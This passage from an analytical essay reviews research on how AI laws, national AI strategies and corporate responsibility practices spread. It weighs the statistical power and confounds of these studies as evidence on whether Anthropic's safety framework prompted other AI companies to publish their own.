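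The study had too few adoptions to show that states ignored each other. DellaVigna and Kim found that in the 2010s, adoption by nearby states raised the odds of passing a law by about half. If an effect of that size was present here, all 27 laws were first adoptions, and half of the state-years were exposed to a neighbor's adoption, the study would have detected the effect only about one time in five, by the simple formula used earlier for safety frameworks. An adopting neighbor would have had to nearly triple the hazard for the study to detect the effect four times out of five. Even these figures overstate the study's power, because its model has fifteen variables and fewer than two adoptions for each.

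The definition of adoption makes influence even harder to detect. The list includes a Utah law creating a research partnership between universities and companies, and a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. There is little reason to expect a state to restrict facial recognition because a neighboring state funded AI research. If states copy particular kinds of AI law, treating them all as one policy will hide much of the copying.

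The clearest results were about the economy. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, which Parinandi and colleagues attribute to legislators' fear of seeming to neglect jobs. Other explanations fit about as well. Unemployment jumped almost everywhere in 2020, when the pandemic also cut short many legislative sessions. Inflation is measured nationally, so every state has the same value in a given year, and the estimate rests on only six yearly figures. Its effect, like that of a single public move by one company, is hard to separate from everything else that changed from year to year. Inflation was also highest in 2022, and the list of bills was last updated that August, so any AI law signed that fall would be missing.

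### Self-driving vehicles

A study of a narrower policy found more support for diffusion. In *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States*, Robles and Mallinson (2024) combined a dyadic analysis of pairs of states with interviews. They found substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organizations and private companies. They interviewed 13 officials from 12 states and concluded that learning rather than competition was the main driver of early adoption, according to Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*.

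This result and the other study's result about neighbors could both be true. If officials learn about self-driving vehicles through national organizations, they hear from states all over the country, and a variable for bordering states will miss most of what they learn.

The interviews mainly support the third premise, that there is a route from one adopter to the next. They are weaker evidence that competition was unimportant. "States don't compete," Robles told Penn State, but the people he describes interviewing were chief information officers, whose work involves cooperating with other states. A governor trying to attract a carmaker's test center might have answered differently. Officials may also be more willing to say they learned from another state than that they feared losing business to it.

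A rival explanation is that the outside organizations involved may have promoted similar laws to many states at once, much as METR promoted safety frameworks to AI companies.

Mallinson and Jansa cite both of these studies as analyses of policies that are still emerging, so the results may change as more states adopt such policies. Parinandi and colleagues found that early votes on AI bills didn't divide the parties much, but by the end of their data the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on other subjects, so ideologically similar states could influence adoption more in later years than they did in this study.

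Researchers who compare the wording of bills disagree somewhat about how much states borrow from each other. The American Civil Liberties Union and CNTR, a research center at Brown University, analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills and write that proposals often borrow and refine each other's language (ACLU and CNTR 2026). But *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 state bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. A shared definition is weak evidence that one state's law prompted another's, because a legislator who has already decided to write a bill still has to define AI and may copy a definition.

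### National AI strategies

Countries offer more adoptions to study. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 that released official AI strategies between 2017 and mid-2025. As with company safety practices, there seems to be no published hazard study of the timing of these releases. The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance* describes a Cambridge project on how AI policies spread between countries and how the traits of the policies and the countries affect their spread. That project may eventually produce such a study.

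For now, researchers have mostly compared what national AI strategies contain. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that human rights and public participation remained underrepresented in them. The study left out 11 strategies that were not in English, which is reasonable when comparing texts, but a hazard study that did the same might wrongly count those countries as not having adopted a strategy.

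Another 30 strategies were still in progress when the data were collected. A country writing a strategy has already decided to have one, so the date work began would be better evidence of what prompted the decision than the publication date.

### Principles at AI companies

*Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) is the nearest thing to a study of AI companies' safety practices, but it examines published principles on responsible AI, a looser kind of commitment that covers matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Ahmed and Jia checked more than 8,700 companies and found 125 sets of principles from 2018 through 2022. If each set belonged to a different company, about 1.4% of the companies had adopted any.

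Ahmed and Jia argue that companies adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and often care about how their employers use AI. Ahmed and Jia linked the principles to records of job advertisements, scientific publications and patents. Each one-unit increase in a company's advertising for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. For a company with the average chance of 1.4%, that would be an increase to about 1.7%. The association was mostly among companies seeking deep learning specialists, who were in shortest supply.

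Ahmed and Jia checked whether companies that work on AI adopt principles simply because they are more aware of its risks. They compared AI research with AI patents, which reflect the work of people who apply the research. Companies that did more AI research were more likely to adopt principles, but those with more AI patents were not. The odds of adoption were also 28% higher for each one-unit increase in collaboration with university researchers, who do most of the research on responsible AI.

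These results fit their explanation well, but they don't rule out every alternative. Companies that publish research and work with universities may care more about their public reputation in general. A company could also adopt principles as part of a plan to build a research team, before it advertises for researchers.

Employees' views clearly mattered in at least one case. In 2018, Google withdrew from competing for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles. Its employees had protested an earlier military contract.

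The study is less useful for the timing argument because it mainly examines who works at a company, not whether a competitor has already adopted. It does provide an alternative explanation for apparent influence. If scientists want the same thing from every employer, companies that hire similar people will adopt similar principles without reacting to each other. This would also explain the heavy overlap in content that Ahmed and Jia found among the principles.

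But recruitment could also be how one company influences another. Once Anthropic has a safety framework, a researcher who wants OpenAI to have one can threaten to leave for Anthropic. An analyst could test this by checking whether demand for researchers predicts adoption more strongly after a company's main rivals for recruits have adopted. If demand predicts adoption just as well before those rivals adopt, researchers' preferences are probably enough to explain adoption.

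### Responsibility programs in Korea

Han and Ito (2023) studied the question about rivals directly in *What explains the spread of corporate social responsibility?*, using event-history analysis of 711 publicly traded Korean companies over twelve years. Corporate social responsibility broadly means voluntary efforts to benefit workers, communities or the environment.

Companies adopted codes earlier when their competitors had done so, and the relationship was stronger for competitors that were not industry leaders. Han and Ito interpret this as competitive pressure, because a company that was emulating others should follow the leader most closely. They also found signs of imitation under social pressure.

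If AI companies behave like the Korean companies, Anthropic didn't need to be the biggest or best-known developer in 2023 to influence the others. This removes one possible objection to Anthropic's claim but supports it only mildly, because Korean companies in many industries may not resemble a few AI developers.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the second premise, because it relates a company's adoption to what its own competitors had done. The main worry is still common causes. Competitors sell to many of the same customers, so if a large foreign buyer starts asking its suppliers about working conditions, several of them may respond within a year or two. A regulator that threatens one industry would have a similar effect. Giving each industry its own baseline hazard in each year would control for such shocks, but if all the companies in an industry have nearly the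 same competitors, it would also remove most of the differences in exposure.

Neither company study lists the threat of regulation among its main findings. Leaving it out of a study of AI safety frameworks would be a serious omission, because governments were pressing the companies throughout. Such a study would need a dated measure of that pressure for each company, based on where the company does business and which laws would apply to it.

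### From hundreds of adopters to eleven

The table compares the number of adoptions available in each field. The last column shows the smallest effect a study would detect four times out of five, using the same simple formula as before and assuming exposure in half of the observations.

| Practice | Possible adopters | Period | Adoptions | Hazard ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | 50 states | 2017–2022 | At most 27 | 2.9 |
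| National AI strategies | About 195 countries | 2017 to mid-2025 | More than 80 | 1.9 |
| Responsible AI principles | More than 8,700 companies | 2018–2022 | 125 | 1.7 |
| Safety frameworks after Anthropic's | 19 companies | October 2023 to December 2025 | 11 | 5.4 |

If 200 of the 711 Korean companies had adopted, Han and Ito could usually have detected an effect that raised the hazard by half. An effect of that size would be very hard to detect among AI companies, even though it could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to adopt first.

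States and countries take years to respond to each other, so yearly data suit them, but eleven companies followed Anthropic within eighteen months. If an analyst used yearly data and measured exposure in the previous year, as Parinandi and colleagues did, OpenAI would count as having had no example to follow, because it published in the same year as Anthropic.

Yearly data would also hide the effect of the Paris deadline. Of the nineteen Seoul signatories other than Anthropic, one published a framework in 2023. Three of the remaining eighteen published in 2024, if Magic did so that year, and seven of the remaining fifteen in 2025. The yearly hazard therefore rises from 5% to 17% to 47%, as it might if each group of adopters encouraged the next. The monthly data show that nearly all of the last rise came in a few weeks around the Paris summit. Studies of other practices that used yearly data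 could have missed the effects of deadlines in the same way.

Some features of these studies would work well for AI companies. Job advertisements are dated, and companies don't publish them to explain their safety policies, so an analyst could use them to measure competition for researchers before adoption. Parinandi and colleagues also ran their analysis with a score for how far each bill got, from no bill to the governor's signature. Companies could be scored similarly, from no public plan to an announcement, a draft and a final framework. OpenAI's announcement in October 2023 and xAI's draft in February 2025 would then count as separate steps, and there would be less need to argue about which step counts as adoption.

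Because there are few AI companies, interviews could cover a larger share of them than of the states. Robles and Mallinson's 13 interviews covered about a quarter of the states, while 13 interviews at different companies would cover most of the Seoul signatories. The people who wrote the companies' frameworks could say when they started, who asked them to, and whether anyone had mentioned Anthropic.
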